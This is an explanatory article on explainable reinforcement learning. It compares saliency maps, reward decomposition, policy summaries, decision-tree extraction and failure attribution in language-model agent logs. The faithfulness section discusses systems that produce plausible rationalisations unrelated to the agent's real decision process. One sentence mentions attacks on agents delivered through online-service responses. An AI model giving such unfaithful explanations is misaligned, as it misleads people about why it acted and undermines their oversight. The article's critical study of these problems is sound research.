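# Explaining AI agents: local and global, intrinsic and post-hoc, and goal-directed explanations

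## AI agents and the ways of sorting explanations

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a program that plays video games, steers a car or books flights for a user. Explaining an agent means telling people why it acts as it does. Most current agents run on neural networks that nobody can read directly, and the field of explainable artificial intelligence develops methods for explaining them. Its branch for agents that learn by trial and error is called explainable reinforcement learning. Researchers sort explanations by whether they cover one decision or behaviour in general, whether they come from the model itself or from something added later, and whether they cite the agent's goals.

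### A Pac-Man agent

The arcade game Pac-Man is a convenient example for introducing the terms used to sort explanations. Pac-Man moves through a maze full of pills while four ghosts chase him. Four larger "power pills" briefly turn the ghosts blue and let Pac-Man eat them.

The *state* is the whole situation at one moment. In *Low-complexity modular policies*, Szita and Lőrincz say that the state in Pac-Man consists of which pills remain, where Pac-Man and the ghosts are and which way they face, which ghosts are blue, and how many lives are left. They estimate that there are about 10^70 possible states. There are four *actions*, one for each direction. In their version of the game, a ghost moves at random a fifth of the time and otherwise heads straight for Pac-Man, so the agent has to respond to the board instead of repeating a memorised sequence of moves.

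*Reward* is the number an agent receives after an action. In the game used by Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the agent receives 1 for eating an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill, 20, 40, 80 and 160 for blue ghosts eaten in succession, and −10 for dying. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. In reinforcement learning, nobody tells the agent how to play; it tries actions, collects rewards and gradually arrives at a policy that earns as much as possible in total. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one complete game.

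Many explanations of such agents start from the *Q-value*, the total future reward that an agent estimates it will get if it takes a given action in a given state and then carries on with its policy:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R_1+\gamma R_2+\gamma^2 R_3+\cdots\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action and $\pi$ the policy. $R_1$ is the reward for this action, $R_2$ the reward for the next one, and so on, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

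Suppose, as an invented example, that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and that, to keep the sum short, only the first five moves count. Five pills lie to Pac-Man's right, one per move, worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 4.1. A blue ghost is five moves to his left. He has an even chance of catching it in time; otherwise it turns dangerous again and kills him. The possible catch adds half of 20 × 0.66 and the possible death subtracts half of 10 × 0.66, for a total of about 3.3, so the agent goes right. Someone who saw only the two totals could not tell that the lower one combines a large possible gain with a large possible loss.

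An agent can learn Q-values by correcting its estimates after every move. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard rule:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right)$$

The agent adds the reward $r$ it has just received to the discounted value of the best action in the new state $s'$, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far it moves. In a tiny maze, the results fit in a table with a row for each state, and a person can see why the agent prefers an action by looking up the row, as *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) points out. A table with a row for each of 10^70 states would be too large to store, so Septon and colleagues used a neural network that takes in the pixels of the screen, passes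 them through several layers and outputs Q-values for the possible moves.

Agents built on language models follow the same loop, but their states, actions and goals take different forms. *From Features to Actions* (2026) describes these agents as working through sequences of observations, reasoning steps and calls to software tools. For an agent that changes airline bookings, the state is roughly the text so far, including the customer's request, the airline's rules and the results of earlier searches. An action is also text, such as a command to the booking system, so the agent isn't limited to four fixed moves. The goal is usually stated in ordinary words, and the model picks its next words without computing Q-values. The model may also write out its reasoning before it acts, but this text may or may not explain the action. Methods that explain a single output from a single input are poorly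 suited to such agents, and *From Features to Actions* argues for explaining the trajectory instead.

### Black boxes and faithful explanations

Researchers call a trained neural network a black box even though anyone with the file can print every number in it. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) write in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can track each of those numbers and use them to understand the entire network. People therefore do not know which features of the input the network picks up, or what it does with them. Their example is a navigation system that sends a driver on a strange route. The route may avoid a traffic jam, but without a reason the driver cannot tell a sensible detour from a fault.

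*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates an explanation's *plausibility*, how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes a system whose explanations can be plausible without being faithful. One model learned to choose actions for reward, and another learned from human players' explanations to turn the first model's internal state into sentences about strategy. A Pac-Man version of this system would produce "I am running from the red ghost" whenever a human player would probably have said so, regardless of what the first model had responded to.

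Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such rationalisations may raise people's trust in an agent when nothing in its decision process supports that trust. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that where an explanation carries legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome. Faithfulness has no simple check, because researchers cannot observe the true decision process directly. They use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results for the same explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

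### Three questions to ask of an explanation

Explanations differ in how much behaviour they cover. A *local* explanation accounts for a single decision, such as why Pac-Man turned left just now. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, produced local explanations as saliency maps, pictures that mark the parts of the screen that most affected the decision. Their method works back from the network's output, layer by layer, to the pixels. A *global* explanation accounts for how the policy behaves in general. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, ran a Pac-Man agent through 50 simulated games and used a program to pick five short clips, each around a moment when the choice of action mattered most according to the agent's own Q-values. Viewers of the clips learn what the agent does in a range of critical situations but not what on the screen it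 was responding to, which a saliency map shows for only one decision.

Explanations also differ in where they come from. The maps and the clips are both *post-hoc*, meaning that a separate procedure makes them for an agent that was not built to supply them. An *intrinsic* explanation is the structure that produces the decision, which the designers made readable. Szita and Lőrincz built a Pac-Man player whose policy is a readable list of if-then rules in order of priority. They print a sample list of nine rules. One of the two at the top makes Pac-Man flee if the nearest ghost is fewer than four steps away, and lower rules cover chasing blue ghosts and not turning back without cause. The researchers supplied the vocabulary, such as "distance to the nearest ghost", and a learning algorithm searched for good combinations. The learned lists outscored a hand-written one and came close to average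 human players. The whole list is a global explanation, while the rule that applies at a given moment is a local one.

| | Local (one decision) | Global (behaviour in general) |
|---|---|---|
| **Intrinsic** | The rule that applies now in a list by Szita and Lőrincz: a ghost is fewer than four steps away, so flee | The full list of rules, with their priorities |
| **Post-hoc** | A saliency map over one frame of the game, from Huber and colleagues | Five clips of high-stakes moments, from Amir and Amir |

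Whether an explanation is local or global is independent of whether it is intrinsic or post-hoc, so all four combinations exist. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which classifies methods for explaining the automated analysis of tissue images, also notes that a method's position on one axis does not determine its position on another. In practice, some combinations are more common than others, and most methods in pathology are post-hoc and local.

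The table does not sort explanations by whether they cite a goal. A *goal-directed* explanation describes what the agent was trying to bring about. Some researchers call this goal-driven explanation, as opposed to data-driven explanation, which points to features of the input. "There is a blue ghost on the board, so Pac-Man heads for it" gives a condition and an action. Szita and Lőrincz add the purpose in their comment on that rule, explaining that ghosts are worth a lot of points and that Pac-Man has to catch them before the blue wears off.

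When an explanation leaves out the agent's goal, people may try to infer it. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two agents trained on a small maze with one ghost. One won by eating the ghost and the other by eating all the food, and survey participants had to guess from visual explanations which objective the agent had. Knowing the rewards would not always help with such a guess. In the game that Septon and colleagues used, a single ordinary pill earns less than anything else Pac-Man can eat, yet an agent trained on those rewards without reweighting went mainly for ordinary pills because the maze holds so many of them.

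### Where the categories came from, and the dispute over them

The split between intrinsic and post-hoc explanation goes back to work on models that make one prediction at a time. In 2016, Lipton criticized papers for calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and divided the proposals into *transparency*, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns "what else can the model tell me?" Lipton thought the division useful but "not absolute", and doubted that any family of models is readable by nature, since a deep decision tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. The paper largely left out reinforcement learning.

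The distinction between local and global explanations began more tentatively. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) included it in a list of hypotheses, to be tested by experiment, about what makes two tasks call for similar explanations. A scientist studying how galaxies form needs the general patterns, while someone asking why a bank rejected a particular loan application needs the reasons for that one decision.

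Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, applied both distinctions to agents and sorted fifteen methods into a four-cell table like the one above. Only three of the fifteen were intrinsic, and three of the post-hoc methods were listed as both local and global. Milani and colleagues reported the same distinctions as background but organised their own survey by the part of the agent's situation that an explanation deals with: the features behind a single action, the training experience and task that led to the behaviour, or the long-term behaviour itself. In the same year, Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, observed that earlier surveys had mostly relied on definitions from general explainable AI, and proposed another scheme.

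Qing and colleagues call the borrowed taxonomy inappropriate for reinforcement learning because it was developed for models that predict from data, whereas an agent interacts with an environment to maximise reward. They object that the old categories ignore reward and policy, which set agents apart from those models. They also say the categories of Milani and colleagues overlap, since a policy written as a readable program explains both single actions and long-term behaviour. Their own four headings are the agent's model, the reward, the state and the task.

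The surveys differ widely in how they classify reward decomposition. This method splits a Q-value into parts, one for each kind of reward, so the 3.3 in the invented position above would split into about +6.6 for the ghost and −3.3 for dying. Puiutta and Veith list the method as post-hoc and global, Septon and colleagues call it intrinsic and local, and Milani and colleagues group it with explanations of the training process and the task.

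The objection from Qing and colleagues is a good argument against treating the two distinctions as a complete classification. The distinctions remain useful, though, because one can still ask whether a reward-based explanation covers one move or the whole policy, and whether the agent was built to supply it. *TREX* (2026), on agents with several objectives, still presents the pair as a commonly used taxonomy, while *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* adds a class between intrinsic and post-hoc for methods that adapt the training algorithm.

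Saulières, drawing on twelve earlier surveys and more than 250 papers, finds no consensus on which taxonomy to adopt, and proposes separating what a method explains from how it explains it. The distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc explanations falls under "how". Under "what", a method can explain the whole policy (global), a single action (local), or a particular sequence of moves, which falls between the two and has no name in the older division.

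## Explaining one decision, one run or a whole policy

A local explanation accounts for the choice of action $a$ in state $s$, while a global explanation makes a claim about the policy across all the states the agent may meet. Nobody can go through 10^70 Pac-Man positions, so a global method has to compress the policy or show a sample of it. The method in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* is a borderline case, because it is called "local" but describes what the policy will do anywhere within a fixed distance of the current state.

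### Saliency maps

One way to find out which features of the state a decision depended on is to alter one feature, run the agent on the altered state, and score the feature by how much the agent's outputs change. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes this general method, which works without access to the inside of the network.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, used the recipe on agents that play old video games. They blurred a small patch of the current frame, left the earlier frames alone, and computed

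$$S(i,j)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I)-\pi_u(I')\rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the frame, $I'$ is the same frame with a blur around pixel $(i,j)$, and $\pi_u$ is the list of scores that the network converts into a probability for each move. If a blur changes the scores of two moves from (2, 1) to (2, −1), the patch gets a value of ½ × 2², or 2. Repeating this across the screen gives the map. The method uses a blur because a plain grey square would add edges and colours that the network might react to.

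Their agent for the tennis-like game Pong beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. The maps showed that while the agent lined up this shot, its scores depended on the position of its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. The researchers concluded that it had learned a precise sequence of moves that works because this opponent is completely predictable. From watching it play, they had thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top.

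That may well be right, but the map alone does not establish it. The network had a memory of earlier frames, so blurring the ball in one frame might change little because the agent could already predict where the ball was going. Playing the agent against a less predictable opponent would test this more directly.

A saliency map also depends on which change in the output it measures. Puri and colleagues illustrate this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position much worse. A formula that measures the change in the value of the position, or in the Q-value of the bishop move, therefore marks White's queen as important. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) explain in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that each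 output of a Q-network is ambiguous because it mixes how good the state is with how good the action is in that state.

The remedy of Puri and colleagues is to look at how a move compares with its alternatives. They turn the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bishop move is worth 5 and the only alternative is worth 3. The bishop move's share is then 0.88. If removing the queen lowers both values by 9, the share is still 0.88, so the queen scores zero. A further term reduces the score of any piece whose removal mainly changes how the other moves compare. In the same position, removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive without affecting the one Stockfish played, so this term lowers the pawn's score. The older maps correctly show that the queen matters to how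 well the game is going, but this is easy to confuse with whether it matters to the choice of move.

### Reward decomposition

A saliency map locates what a decision depended on but does not tell anyone what the agent stood to gain. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of a racing agent that swerves, either to head for the goal or to avoid an obstacle. Reward decomposition can tell the two apart, because they show up in different parts of the Q-value, written $Q_c$ for reward of kind $c$:

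$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q_c(s,a)$$

Take an invented Pac-Man position in which the agent can go up or down.

| Kind of reward | Up | Down | Up minus down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pills | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| Power pills | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Blue ghosts | 10 | 1.5 | +8.5 |
| Dying | −4 | −1 | −3 |
| **Total Q-value** | **9** | **8** | **+1** |

The totals are close, but the last column shows that the two plans are different. The agent goes up to chase ghosts, which carries a higher risk of death than going down to collect pills.

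With ten or more kinds of reward, as in the strategy game Dota 2, such a column becomes hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it by first keeping the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. In the table, the disadvantages total 8 and the ghosts alone contribute 8.5, so the ghosts are enough. They then add the fewest disadvantages needed to show that every listed advantage was necessary, preferring larger ones. Here, the pills are enough. The short version is "up for the ghosts, in spite of the pills". It omits the extra risk of dying, which a person watching might most want to know about.

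The researchers found the full breakdown useful for catching faults. In a spacecraft-landing game, the designers had added "shaping" rewards, extra points for things like approaching the pad, to make learning easier. The breakdown showed that points for speed and distance determined the agent's choices close to the ground, where the danger of crashing should have mattered most. The researchers also found positive Q-values for rewards that could only be penalties, and traced them to the software that adjusts the network's weights.

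How an agent learns the parts affects what they mean. An earlier training method, the hybrid reward architecture, updates each part as if the agent's next move would be the best one for that kind of reward alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried it in a small grid game, where the agent stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall. Opening the chest would have ended the game, leaving some gold elsewhere uncollected. For walking into the wall, the gold part was computed as if the agent would then go for the gold, and the treasure part as if it would go for the chest, so the sum counted both. Their own method updates every part using the one next move with the highest total. They prove that the parts then converge to their correct values when the values fit in a table.

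Septon and colleagues used the older method for their Pac-Man agents and describe the parts as reflecting the agent's true decision-making. They are right in the sense that the agent adds up exactly these numbers to pick its move. But by Juozapaitis and colleagues' argument, the numbers need not match the rewards the agent would later collect.

### Strategy summaries

To choose the clips for a strategy summary, the HIGHLIGHTS method of Amir and Amir scores each state by the gap between the best and the worst action available:

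$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

A state with two actions worth 10 and 9.8 scores 0.2, the difference between the two values, so the choice there barely affects how well the agent does. A state with actions worth 10 and −50 scores 60, and watching the agent act there shows a viewer whether it avoids a disaster.

As the agent plays, the program keeps a short list of the highest-scoring states so far. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the lowest-scoring one if its own score is higher. Each entry comes with a clip of 40 steps, ten of them after the chosen moment, because a single frame of a car on a road would mean little. After adding a clip, the program waits 50 steps so that clips do not overlap. The list can still fill up with near-copies of one kind of emergency. A variant therefore compares a new state with the most similar one already on the list, so a less dramatic but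 different scene can stay on the list. Researchers still use HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline, for instance in *From Actions to Words* (2025), a paper on summarising policies in text.

The formula is sensitive to actions that no sensible agent would take. If the state with actions worth 10 and −50 gains a third action worth 9.8, its score is still 60, although the choice between the two best actions hardly matters. Septon and colleagues used a version of Pac-Man with nine actions, several of them redundant and always low in value, so they measured the gap between the best and second-best actions instead. The three-action state scores only 0.2 by this measure, which picks out states where only one move is right rather than states where something could go badly wrong.

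Both versions rely on the agent's own Q-values, and Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may fail to recognise the states that people would consider important. An agent that has not learned that a corner is a trap will not assign a low value to entering it, so the corner may never appear in the clips. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the related criticism that choosing moments by large gaps in value produces clips of the agent's best performance. It proposes further criteria intended to show the agent's limitations as well.

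Other global methods compress the policy instead of sampling it. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts with all states in a single group and repeatedly splits the groups along the most important features. A reader can look up one decision in the resulting graph of groups and see where it fits into the agent's overall behaviour.

### Whether local explanations add up

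Averaging local explanations to get a global one can hide how a feature's effect varies between cases. Many tools average feature attributions, the scores for how much each input feature pushed a particular output up or down. If a feature pushes the output up by 5 in half of all cases and down by 5 in the other half, its average is zero, the same as for a feature that does nothing. Averaging the sizes and ignoring the signs gives 5, but it also gives 5 for a feature that adds 5 every time and for one that moves the output by 50 in a tenth of cases and has no effect in the rest.

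In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) point out that common tools ignore the signs in this way. They examined a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by average size but were among the three strongest features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours were among the top three for 34%, although their average was much lower. A few extreme cases put capital losses second by range (the difference between a feature's highest and lowest scores), though they ranked eighth by average. The researchers suggest showing several rankings side by side. The developers who tried this became less sure that they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped.

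Agents add another difficulty, because an agent's policy partly determines which states it meets and therefore which cases go into the average. A driving agent, for example, might spend nearly all its time on open road. Suppose lane markings shift its output by 5 in every frame, and a pedestrian shifts it by 50 in one frame out of a hundred. Averaged over all frames, pedestrians shift the output by 0.5, a tenth as much as lane markings. Someone who saw only the averages could wrongly conclude that the car barely reacts to people.

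Anyone who presents local explanations also has to choose which states to explain, as Septon and colleagues note. They attached the same kind of reward bars either to high-stakes states or to states drawn at random from the agent's games, where common situations dominate. Most researchers make this choice more casually. Greydanus and colleagues watched saliency videos of three games per agent and noted the strategies that stood out. Each map is local, but their conclusions about strategy rest on selected moments. A passenger who asks why the car braked just now has already picked the state, but when a developer picks ten saliency maps for a report, readers will tend to take them as typical unless the report gives the selection rule.

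### The trajectory as a unit of explanation

Some questions about agents concern a whole run, which is more than one decision but less than the whole policy. Suppose that a customer asks an airline agent to move a flight to the 16th, and at step 3 the agent writes down the 15th. It searches for flights on the 15th, compares them, and at step 12 books the cheapest. A local explanation of step 12 would be that the agent had the 15th in its notes and chose the cheapest flight that day, which is accurate but useless for finding the mistake. A global explanation might reveal that the agent often loses track of details, but not that it did so in this run, or at which step.

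*FALAT* (2026), a method for tracing failures in language-model agents, addresses the problem that a later action may look wrong only because it depends on an earlier mistake, so checking each step in isolation will blame the wrong ones. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a single early step can introduce the fatal error in a run of hundreds of steps. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) contrasts these agents, which can carry on silently to a wrong result, with ordinary programs, which raise an error where they fail.

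Agents trained by reinforcement learning raise the same need. *TREX* cuts their runs into segments of 20 steps and groups similar segments, such as the long leaps and short strides of a simulated running robot. To measure what a group contributes, it trains one imitation of the agent on all the segments and another with that group left out. If the imitation trained without leaps is slower but uses less energy, the leaps were part of how the agent traded speed against energy. If it is slower and also uses more energy, it may have had too little to learn from, so *TREX* gives most weight to changes where one measure improves and the other worsens. However, it examines the original agent only indirectly, through the imitations.

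### Checking the logs of language-model agents

*From Features to Actions* (February 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare feature attribution with explanations of whole runs. To test attribution, the researchers trained two small models to decide whether a job advertisement was for an IT post. They then altered the advertisements slightly and checked whether the attribution methods still ranked the words in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the order was the same, and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated. The correlation was 0.86 for the simpler model, a logistic regression on word frequencies, and 0.61 for the other, a neural network.

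For agents, they collected complete logs from two benchmarks. OpenAI's o4-mini attempted the 50 customer-service tasks in TAU-bench Airline, such as rebooking a flight, and GPT-4.1 attempted 33 tasks in AssistantBench that require searching the web. GPT-5 then read each log, without being given the outcome, and judged whether the agent had violated any of six rules: act in line with the user's intent, stick to the plan, call tools correctly, choose suitable tools, track the task's state consistently, and recover from errors.

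On the airline tasks, the judge found inconsistent state tracking in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with this violation succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it. The 49% reduction in the paper's abstract is the relative difference between these success rates; the absolute difference is 36 percentage points. The pattern did not recur on AssistantBench, where the judge found the violation in 45.2% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones (one of only two).

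The researchers conclude that attribution suits static predictions and that diagnosing an agent requires its logs. The conclusion is plausible, but the numbers support it less than they seem to. The 0.86 measures how stable some word rankings are for job advertisements. The study has no equivalent measure for agents, and it did not apply attribution to their individual decisions. Instead, it reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no answers from the judge, trained a small model to predict success from them, and computed attributions for that model. Intent, state tracking and tool use ranked highest. As the researchers say, this describes what the small model relied on, not why any particular run failed. The better argument for using logs is the conceptual one that a list of influential words cannot express "the agent wrote down the wrong date at step 3".

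The airline result is also based on few runs. The percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper lists 22 failures and 28 successes. If violations and outcomes were unrelated, a gap this large would still appear in about one sample in sixty, and the study made twelve such comparisons. On AssistantBench, the judge found unsuitable tool choices in almost half of the failures and in neither of the two successes, and the researchers call such mistakes decisive. But if these mistakes were unrelated to outcomes, two runs would both be free of them more than a quarter of the time.

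The judge was not told the outcome, but it could infer failure from a log that ends in an apology or a string of error messages, and might then look harder for violations. The researchers acknowledge that the judge introduces subjectivity, and they leave human checks to future work. Results on a harder task, finding the exact step where a run went wrong, also give reason for caution. The best versions of *FALAT* found that step in 46.0% of automatically generated failures and 29.1% of hand-crafted ones, which was still better than asking a language model directly.

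Even perfect labels would not show why runs fail. Losing track of the booking may cause the failure, or a difficult task may cause both. In the airline tasks, the judge found incorrect tool calls more often in successful runs than in failed ones. A simple causal reading would imply that incorrect calls help agents succeed, which is implausible. The researchers suggest that the agents in successful runs may have been attempting more complex operations, and they describe their findings as primarily correlational.

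### Re-running the agent

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that no label read off a finished log can separate a cause of a failure from something that merely accompanies it. In their example, a set of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services. Since 84.6% of the tasks they had classified delivered the attack that way, the first figure does not show that agents are especially vulnerable to attacks through those responses.

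They propose stopping the agent partway, changing only the part of its history that supposedly caused the failure, and letting it continue. In the airline example, one would restore the run to just before the booking, correct the date in the agent's notes, and see whether it books the right flight. If the agent has already cancelled the old ticket by that point, correcting the notes will not bring the ticket back, so the test combines a corrected history with an environment that the failed run has already changed.

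*CausalFlow* (2026) applies a version of this idea. It treats a step as responsible if replacing it and running the rest again turns failure into success. A language model suggests several small corrections for each step, and only one of them has to succeed. By this standard, step 3 is responsible for the wrong booking, but step 12 may be as well, since booking a flight on the 16th at that point would also have saved the run. The score identifies steps where the run could have been saved, which may include more than the step where the error began. A lucky re-run could also make a step seem responsible when it wasn't. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) accounts for luck by resampling a step and measuring how the whole distribution of outcomes shifts, though its validation so far uses artificial examples with known causes.

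All of this depends on a restored run picking up where the original stopped. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random, with a fixed rule in place of a language model. They saved 24 states and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the current position in the random number sequence, and the differences disappeared once the researchers recorded it. The final scores never differed, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. Exact replay may be impossible with language models that run on a provider's servers. Researchers then have to continue the run many times, with and without the change, and compare how often each outcome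 occurs.

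## What makes an explanation intrinsic or post-hoc

Puiutta and Veith distinguish intrinsic from post-hoc explanations by timing. In their account, an intrinsic model is readable from training onwards because its designers restricted its complexity, while a post-hoc explanation comes from creating a second, simpler model to analyse a finished one. This definition combines three tests (timing, restricted complexity and the use of a second model) that usually give the same result but can give different ones.

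The *timing* test is whether training the agent produced the explanation or someone made it afterwards. The *source* test is whether the explanation is part of what picks the action. One way to check is to edit it. Deleting the "flee" rule from Szita and Lőrincz's list would change how Pac-Man plays, but erasing a bright patch from a saliency map would not affect the agent's actions. The *constraint* test is whether the designers restricted the model to a human-readable form, for instance by limiting the number of rules.

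Researchers use different tests to classify explanations as intrinsic or post-hoc. Milani and colleagues use the source test when they define post-hoc interpretability as creating an additional model to explain an existing one. *TREX* first distinguishes the two by when explanations are generated, but then defines intrinsic methods by how designers construct the agent. Puiutta and Veith give saliency maps as an example of post-hoc explanation, although a saliency map is not a second model.

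### Decision trees

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, ending in an action. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes optimising such a tree directly as the agent's policy. A small tree passes all three tests: it exists when training ends, it picks the actions, and its designers kept it readable.

Other researchers first train a neural network and then extract a decision tree from it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) did this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* with a method called VIPER. They wanted to prove that a controller is safe, which is much easier for a tree than for a network. VIPER records the network's games and fits a tree that predicts its moves. The tree then plays, makes mistakes, and reaches states that the network had avoided. VIPER adds the moves the network would make in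 those states to the data, fits a new tree, and repeats the process for many rounds.

VIPER also concentrates on states where a mistake would be expensive. It samples each state in proportion to

$$\tilde{\ell}(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the total future reward the network can expect from state $s$ if it follows its own policy. For a network that always picks its best-valued move, this is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. In Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and outcomes together) for a perfect score, while an earlier method without this weighting needed 7,967.

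Whether the tree is an intrinsic or post-hoc explanation depends on what it is supposed to explain. In a simplified version of Pong, VIPER extracted a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test games. However, a verification program found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree moves the paddle back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, although the researchers could not rule out other failures. The tree is therefore an inaccurate post-hoc explanation of what the network does there, but if the tree itself controls the paddle, it is an intrinsic explanation and correctly explains the miss.

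To repair the controller, Bastani and colleagues added a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer move in the problem region, and then proved that the repaired controller never loses. Editing the tree changed the behaviour because the tree was the controller, whereas editing a tree that only described the network would have left the network unchanged.

Surveys classify these methods inconsistently because they do not always separate the two uses. Puiutta and Veith list a related method, which searches for a readable program that imitates a network, as intrinsic. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2023) groups that method and VIPER with post-hoc explainers. In the car-racing experiment that Puiutta and Veith describe, the program itself drove the car, more slowly but more smoothly than a network. The program is an intrinsic explanation of its own driving, but not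 of the network it imitated.

A tree can also pass the timing and source tests but be unreadable because its designers didn't limit its size enough. For a simulated running robot, VIPER produced a tree with 9,757 nodes, which scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that one can always list the rules behind a particular action of a VIPER tree, but people cannot work through the computations of a very deep one.

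### Explanations learned during training

An explanation can be learned during training and still play no part in the agent's decisions. Puiutta and Veith describe an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II whose designers drew a graph of how actions affect things such as the number of troops. While the agent learned to play, separate regression models were trained to estimate the strengths of these effects. The explanations come from the graph and the regressions, but the agent's policy chooses the moves. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classify this method as transparent because the agent and the explanation are learned together, while Puiutta and Veith list it as post-hoc. Belief maps, which an agent learns alongside its Q-values, also play no part in its decisions.

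Reward decomposition goes further, since the agent adds up the parts to choose its move. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), the agent learns these parts in training by receiving each type of reward separately at every step, while still learning to maximise the total. This version passes the timing and source tests, so Puiutta and Veith's post-hoc label conflicts with their own definition. Heuillet and colleagues classify it as transparent.

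The constraint test gives a mixed result. The designers made the final sum readable, but Septon and colleagues note that the parts can share several lower layers of the network. A person can see that the agent expects 8.5 more points from ghosts if it goes up, but not how the network computed that number. Researchers originally split rewards to speed up learning, not to make them readable.

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) adds a decomposition to agents that others had already trained on Atari games. It splits the Q-value by when the agent expects each reward. In the paper's example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.26 for the chest and 3.52 for the coins. The decomposition separates the chest's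 value into a single late reward, (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26), and the coins' value into four smaller rewards that start earlier, (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81).

To produce these numbers, the researchers enlarged the network's output and retrained it with the original agent as a teacher. The retrained agents came close to their teachers' scores. The decomposition is part of the retrained agent, which picks its action by adding up the parts, but it was not part of the original. If it were used to explain the teacher, it would have the same weakness as a VIPER tree, because the two agents might expect different rewards even where they choose the same move.

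Towers and colleagues also found that training the network only on the total did not make the individual parts correct. A total of 3.52 can be split in infinitely many ways, so each part needed its own training target. Passing the source test therefore does not guarantee that a label is correct. An output labeled "reward in three steps" would help to pick the action even if it contained some other share of the total.

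Patel and colleagues left the agent unchanged and trained a separate predictor on replayed recordings of real network conditions. Their agents were controllers for tasks such as video streaming, where operators cannot accept a loss of performance. For each choice, the predictor estimates the future reward from picture quality and the penalties for changes in quality and for stalling. In one example, a controller chose medium quality in one state and high quality in another that looked nearly the same. LIME, a common method for finding influential features, gave similar features for both choices. The predictor showed that high quality would probably cause a stall in the first state but not in the second.

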